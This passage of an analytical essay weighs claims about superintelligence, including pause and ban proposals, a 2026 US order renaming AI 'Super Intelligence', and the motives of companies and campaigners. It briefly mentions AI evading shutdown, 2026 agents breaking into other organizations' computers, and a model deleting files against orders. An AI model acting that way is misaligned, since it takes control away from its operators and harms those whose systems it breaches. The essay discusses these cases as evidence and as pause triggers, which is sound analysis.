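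**Preparation** costs more, but it needs only the assumption that AI will cause some kind of serious trouble. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), another essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biology. These measures would also help against criminals who don't use AI. They concede that governments have done little of this so far. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI, adds that the necessary institutions take years to build, so governments can't wait until the most capable systems exist.

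The case for some preparations does depend on how likely the sample claim is. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor making powerful AI widely available, partly so that defenders can use it. They admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend going ahead cautiously. Someone who gives the sample claim a probability of several per cent has good reason to leave wide availability out of their preparations.

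Governments could agree now to pause the training of more capable AI if a specified event happens. In the earlier forecasts, the believer gave the sample claim a 40% chance of coming true and the sceptic gave it 2%. Suppose its coming true would do 1,000 units of harm, and a pause would prevent 400 of them but do 30 units of harm itself. A pause is then worthwhile if the claim's probability is above 7.5%, so only the believer wants one now. But if METR reports that an AI kept running for thirty days after its operators tried to switch it off, the sceptic's probability rises to 20%, and both want a pause. They can therefore both sign an agreement today to pause if that happens, although the believer will think it too weak.

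The event has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Thirty days of failed attempts to shut the AI down may be too long to wait if it is already very capable, so a better agreement would also include earlier signs, such as success at evading shutdown in a realistic test. Inspectors would have to be ready beforehand, because countries are unlikely to stop if they can't tell whether their rivals have stopped.

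**A ban** needs the most support, because the danger has to be serious, the ban has to reduce it, and milder measures have to be inadequate. Scher and colleagues think all three are true, and propose a halt that could last for decades. They admit that it would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

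Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger its justification should be. They also doubt that restrictions would work. Inspectors can partly control nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and competitors can match the best models within months.

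Scher and colleagues reply in effect that AI does have an equivalent of uranium, because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. The two sides are partly addressing different problems. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly considering how to keep existing AI abilities from criminals and hostile states, which is very hard once the models are public. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from training a far more capable model, and chip controls are better suited to that. But as training methods improve, developers need fewer chips for the same result. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, which limits freedom more and makes the treaty harder to enforce.

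### What each version of the sample claim can support

The sample claim has changed a good deal since it mentioned ants, and its versions don't all justify the same response.

| Version | Weight it deserves | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will be to us as we are to ants and will end human control | Very little: the comparison is not evidence of the gap or the outcome | Asking the speaker for a better version |
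| An AI will one day beat teams of ten experts at nearly everything | Substantial as a possibility, less for any particular date | Measurement, and preparation for major changes |
| By the end of 2076 such an AI will win, and its operators will then fail for a year to stop it | More than negligible, but nobody has earned an exact figure | Incident reporting, preparation and an agreement on when to pause |
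| The same claim, after an AI has evaded shutdown for thirty days outside a test | Much more, even from sceptics | The pause itself |

To justify a ban under any of these versions, its supporters also have to show that it would work and that a conditional pause would come too late. If they can show both, even a modest probability of the danger could be enough, because the ban would then be the only response that arrived in time.

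## Telling evidence from alarm and promotion

Many people who talk about superintelligence want something from their listeners, such as money, votes or a new law. They use the word in three ways:

- As a **hypothesis**, it says what a machine will be able to do, and evidence can make it more or less probable.
- As a **warning**, it asks people to prevent something.
- As a **sales pitch**, it asks people to buy, invest or approve.

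"An AI will beat teams of ten experts by the end of 2076" can be a hypothesis in a forecasting contest, a warning in a petition or a sales pitch in a share prospectus. The evidence for it is the same in each case, but someone who wants a signature or an investment has less reason to mention the weak points.

### The renaming of AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations, contracts and grants can keep the old wording. The order's opening section says that today's systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", according to the full text printed by Hindustan Times. But the order defines the new term the same way US law already defines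 "artificial intelligence".

That meaning comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people set, so a spam filter probably qualifies.

The draft treaty discussed earlier made "superintelligence could destroy humanity" true by definition. The order does the same for "Super Intelligence has arrived", which has been true for decades under the order's definition. Anyone who hears that sentence with Bostrom's definition in mind will believe a much stronger claim, for which the order contains no evidence. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

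MeriTalk reports that Trump's stated reason for renaming AI was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times says the aim was to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on it. Accuracy seems to have played a small part in the choice of name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

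The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a separate legal definition. As of November 29, no news outlet had reported that he had delivered one, and the contents of any proposal are not publicly known. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

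A good proposal could fix much of the problem by naming tasks, a comparison group and a margin. But the order asks for a definition that reflects the abilities described in its opening section, such as amplifying "human ingenuity" and unlocking "new forms of creativity", and no tester could determine whether a machine met such a definition.

On the day of the deadline, Trump complained about a television host who kept saying "artificial". He wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence". Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably need a formal process, and companies could challenge it as a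 violation of free speech. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that Trump had already written in October that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY".

Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They meant one type of AI, but under the order's definition, a ban on superintelligence would also outlaw spam filters. The order cannot change what a bill means, but people who hear politicians and officials use the word now have to ask each of them what they mean by it.

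### Which companies took up the word

The order places no duty on private companies, but some adopted its language in their autumn results. The Korean article *AI 대신 SI* ("SI instead of AI"; Moon, 2026) compares several of these companies. The table adds IBM and some details from other reports.

| Company | Wording in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | Uses "SI" in its quarterly report, including as the name of a business segment |
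| Tesla | Elon Musk said "AI or SI" while discussing robots |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg promised personal superintelligence for everyone |
| IBM | "Super Intelligence" in the press release, "AI" on the call with analysts |
| Microsoft | "AI" in its results, but "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders |
| Amazon and Alphabet | "AI" |

Reports conflict on whether Microsoft dropped "AI" from its earnings release. The weakest source is a social media post saying it did, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeats. Moon says Microsoft kept the term, as does Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, which relies on a CNBC report.

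SpaceX's "Super Intelligence" segment had $7.6 billion in revenue in the quarter from renting out computing capacity and running the chatbot Grok, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. Because of the segment's new name, an investor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is already on sale.

In a press release, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that clients are "deploying Super Intelligence" in ways that transform entire operating models (IBM, 2026). On a call the same day, he said that "Enterprise AI is entering its next phase" (Kovar, 2026, *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*). If a speaker could say "AI" instead without changing the meaning, the word "super" was only there for its effect on the audience.

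The order doesn't explain Meta's wording, because the company was already talking about "personal superintelligence" by July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026). Tech Brew (2025) reported that Zuckerberg spent most of an earnings call that month on the subject. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quotes a more recent promise from Zuckerberg, that Muse, Meta's AI, "is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone". He had an obvious interest in making it, because Meta was selling stock that week as part of a plan to raise nearly $100 billion.

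### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known warning to use the word is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it ("strong public buy-in"). Its preamble says that leading AI companies aim to build systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

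More than 800 people signed the statement at first, and the total later passed 100,000. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Their range of politics makes it hard to call the statement one party's project, but most of them have no special knowledge of AI, so that range doesn't make the statement more likely to be true. Hinton's and Bengio's opinions deserve more weight, though other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, disagree with them.

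The Institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The Institute had an interest in this result, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop forever. The poll is evidence about what Americans want, and therefore about public buy-in, but not about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

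Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It does leave out who would enforce the prohibition, which systems it would cover, and how anyone would recognize a scientific consensus. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, replied to another common criticism by saying it was not a ban in the usual sense. He called it a demand for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction.

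Scientists might also be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe until somebody has built one, which would make a temporary prohibition permanent. This depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, which was also the main question about premise 7 of the book. People who think engineers can learn a lot from weaker AIs should expect the prohibition to end one day. Those who think engineers can learn very little have to choose between a permanent ban and building a superintelligence without knowing whether it is safe, a choice the statement does not address.

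### Does the warning distract from present harms?

AI programs have already made unfair decisions about jobs and loans, and people use them for fraud and surveillance. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various risks.

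The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already more worried about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that readers who hear about superintelligence stop caring about biased software.

The experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a legislature's time and a research fund's money are limited. If a committee has time for twenty hearings and gives eight of them to superintelligence, it has twelve left for everything else, even if its members are just as worried about biased software as before. Reading a few headlines in a survey may also affect people differently than years of news coverage.

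To test the charge, researchers would have to compare how much hearing time and grant money went to present harms before and after a prominent warning, and check whether the totals also grew. A warning might bring new money to the whole field, so research on present harms could gain funding even if its share fell. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both hiring software and the systemic risks of the largest models, so a legislature can deal with both in one law. But the Act can't show how strict the rules on hiring would have been if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

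Even if discussing superintelligence uses up a committee's time, that is not evidence against the danger. People who raise this objection are arguing about priorities, which depend on how likely and how bad each harm is.

### Who gains from regulation?

Critics also accuse AI companies of encouraging fear of superintelligence to win regulation that keeps out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation can favor large companies by imposing fixed costs. A $10 million annual license fee takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

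Supporters of the charge can point to the Senate testimony of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who said in May 2023 that the US government should license the most capable AI models. Later that year, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists want to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers support them because a ban is good for business.

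Yandle's story explains how sincere people can help self-interested ones, but it doesn't show that this has happened with AI. The companies' lobbying on actual laws is better evidence, and it mostly counts against the idea that they use fear to win rules that shut out small rivals. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Very few small companies could afford to train such a model, so the bill would have burdened large companies most. A company trying to shut out small rivals would have been more likely to ask for a lower threshold.

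Large companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. Duprey (2026) says in *Gang of 3* that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, each called the White House in September 2026 to oppose AI regulation, and that a proposed federal oversight body then disappeared. This sequence doesn't prove that the calls were the cause, and a short article on an investment site is a weak source for what happened. Stanciuc (2026) says in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* that Trump had lunch with the heads of several technology companies later that month and endorsed letting the industry regulate itself.

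On the same day, he and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for the most capable models. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. These six large companies may therefore have helped set a standard for all their competitors without any new law. That would fit Stigler's theory fairly well, though the standard might still be a good one.

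Someone who suspects regulatory capture should ask who would pay for a particular rule and who would be exempt. The answer may be a good reason to change the rule, but it doesn't show whether the danger exists, because companies can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

### Cegłowski's talk, ten years later

Both charges appeared in some form long before today's companies became powerful. In 2016, Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said the pressing ethical questions about machine learning concern how people use it to exploit others, and that fear of superintelligence had become something like a religion for clever people in technology. He also gave about a dozen arguments against the idea itself, some of which are more convincing today than others.

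Cegłowski was right about how AI would progress. He said its successes came from feeding enormous amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks, and later language models did this on a much larger scale. He added that a trained network is opaque, so an AI would have no obvious place to improve itself. He compared self-improvement to repeatedly operating on the part of a surgeon's brain that is good at surgery until she becomes the best surgeon who ever lived.

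That argument is weaker now. An AI doesn't have to understand or edit its own numbers to help write the software and run the experiments that produce its successor, much as parents can teach a child without understanding either brain. Programmers at AI companies already use AI for a lot of this work. It is still uncertain whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

Cegłowski also argued that an artificial mind might need a long childhood interacting with the world, as people do. But language models have learned to program and solve difficult mathematical problems within months, mostly from text and automated practice. He suggested that a superintelligence might be unambitious, like a brilliant roommate of his who spent most of his time lounging around. But the AI agents of 2026 pursued their goals persistently enough to break into other organizations' computers. Developers train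 agents to finish tasks, which would probably remove any laziness.

The incidents of 2026 support one of his arguments. He said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they could hardly write a perfect moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. He meant this as a reason to doubt the plans of people who worry about AI, but if engineers make many mistakes and somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, it is a reason to worry more.

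Later events have done little to weaken Cegłowski's best-known example. If Stephen Hawking had wanted to put an unwilling cat in a carrier, his intelligence would have been of little use to him. Kraus's reply to the story of Sable relies on the same distinction between intelligence and power. Cegłowski's complaint about vague definitions has become more relevant, since the US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

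### Promises that nobody can test

The same standards apply to people who promise great benefits. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman wrote that with AI's help, triumphs such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics would "eventually become commonplace". Like "one day" in the sample claim, "eventually" gives no date, and nobody knows how we would tell whether we had discovered all of physics.

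Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made a more testable promise in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, including the prevention of nearly all infectious disease. The period starts when powerful AI arrives, so someone would have to decide when that had happened. If deaths from infectious disease had hardly changed ten years later, he would have been wrong. His company sells AI, so readers still have reason to be cautious about the prediction.

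Promises can also lead to something like Pascal's mugging. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent every death, a ten-year ban on it would lead to about 600 million preventable deaths. If the chance that an early superintelligence would do this is only 1%, the expected loss from the ban is 6 million lives. A supporter of the ban can answer that a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Neither 1% comes from a measurement, so a person who rejects one calculation because its probability is a guess should also reject the other, or accept that both deserve some weight.

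Promises are easier to test than warnings of extinction, because people can usually try small versions of them safely. A company that says its AI will cure most diseases can start by curing one, and patients and rival laboratories can confirm the result.

### A danger that people averted

In the 1990s, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of each year. A program would calculate the age of somebody born in 1970 as 99 − 70 = 29 in 1999, but as 00 − 70 = −70 in 2000. Experts warned that this "Y2K problem" could cause power stations, banks and hospitals to fail at the start of 2000. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the problem had been a false alarm.

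People who warn about AI often mention Y2K because a danger averted by hard work looks the same afterwards as one that never existed. A quiet New Year is therefore weak evidence that the problem was trivial. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50% chance the problem was serious. The chance of a quiet night was 90% if the problem was serious but programmers had made thorough repairs, and 99% if it was trivial. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 0.91, so the quiet night lowers the probability that the problem was serious only from 50% to about 48%.

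Computers that nobody repaired are much better evidence. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome. The fault was real and could do harm. But sceptics point out that countries such as Italy made far less effort to repair their computers and also had few problems. If there were only a 30% chance of so few problems in such a country when the underlying fault was serious, the ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.99, and the probability that the fault was serious would fall from 50% to about 23%. However, those countries may have depended less on old software, or used programs that foreign companies had already repaired.

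We can plausibly conclude that the problem was real and that some of the spending was unnecessary, but only because repaired and unrepaired systems existed side by side.

Y2K is therefore a limited comparison for superintelligence. Programmers could also test for Y2K in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody can run an equivalent test on an AI that hasn't been built. People can always explain a disaster's absence by saying they prevented it, so anyone who expects to make that claim should say beforehand what would happen without the prevention. They might predict, for example, that models without a certain safety method will evade shutdown ten times as often in realistic tests as models with it. If both groups behave equally well, their good behavior can't be credited to the method.

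### Four signs, and three claims to try them on

No one can read a speaker's mind, but we can check what the speaker has supplied. Four signs help to distinguish a hypothesis from a warning or sales pitch that has little behind it:

1. The speaker states a definition.
2. The speaker names a measure.
3. The speaker says what result would change their mind.
4. The speaker declares any interest in being believed.

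This section applies them to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, IBM's press release and Andreessen's essay. Andreessen dismisses the danger, arguing that AI has no goals because it is not alive. He says a machine will no more come alive than a toaster will.

| | Warning: the *Statement* | Promotion: IBM | Dismissal: Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Yes, briefly, in the preamble | None | None that would settle the dispute |
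| Measure | None | Revenue and profit, but nothing about intelligence | None |
| What would change the speaker's mind | Partly: scientific consensus and public support would lift the ban | Nothing | Nothing |
| Interests | Open: the sponsor campaigns on AI, and the signatories give their names | Obvious: it is addressed to investors | Obvious: his firm invests in technology |

The *Statement* does best, though not well. It names the conditions for ending the prohibition, including a consensus among scientists. But a consensus is an opinion about evidence, and the text doesn't say what evidence should persuade the scientists. Adding a list of tests could improve it.

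None of the exact figures in IBM's release, such as quarterly revenue of $17.1 billion, up 5%, measures what the software can do, though they may make the whole document seem precise. The claim about Super Intelligence would read the same whether IBM's clients had installed software that could do brilliant scientific work or a better system for sorting invoices.

Andreessen's essay is the most surprising failure because he calls the fear of AI unscientific and asks, fairly, what would falsify it. His own argument assumes that only living things can have goals in any sense that matters. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only an AI that acts as if it wants things, as a chess program does, and experiments can test for that behavior. Andreessen also promises that AI will save the world without saying what result would prove him wrong.

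A claim can pass all four tests and still be false. The sample claim now has a definition, a contest to measure ability and several results that would refute it. If its author also discloses that they work for a safety charity or own shares in an AI company, it passes all four. That makes it worth investigating, but how likely it is to be true still depends on the evidence.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

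A claim about AI can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, but people often stop examining a claim once they have found a motive. They say, perhaps correctly, that AI companies exaggerate to attract investors, that safety groups exaggerate to attract donors, or that sceptics are protecting their businesses from regulation.

We can use likelihood ratios to work out how much a motive matters. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the announcement attracts money either way. Suppose a researcher with nothing to gain has a 60% chance of saying so if it is near and a 10% chance if it isn't. If we first thought there was a 10% chance that superintelligence was near, we should raise that to about 11% after hearing only the executive, or to 40% after hearing only the researcher.

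If an executive has a motive to exaggerate, their announcement is almost worthless as evidence for the claim, but that doesn't make it evidence against the claim. It would count against the claim only if we had reason to think the executive was less likely to make the announcement if the claim were true than if it were false.

Statements against a speaker's interest usually deserve more weight. A company that reports a dangerous fault in its own model risks losing customers, which makes the report more credible than a boast. This principle is harder to apply to AI than to most industries, because "our product may be too powerful" is also a boast. A specific finding, such as that the model deleted files against orders in 3% of tests, has much less advertising value than a general warning about the end of the world.

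Anyone can check a proof, rerun a published test or look for a missing premise, and the result will be the same whoever wrote it. A speaker's motives matter most when we have only their word. This is often the case with AI companies, because only they can test a model before its release, and they choose which results to publish. An outside auditor who could repeat the tests and publish the results without the company's permission would do more to resolve doubts about the company's claims than speculation about its motives.
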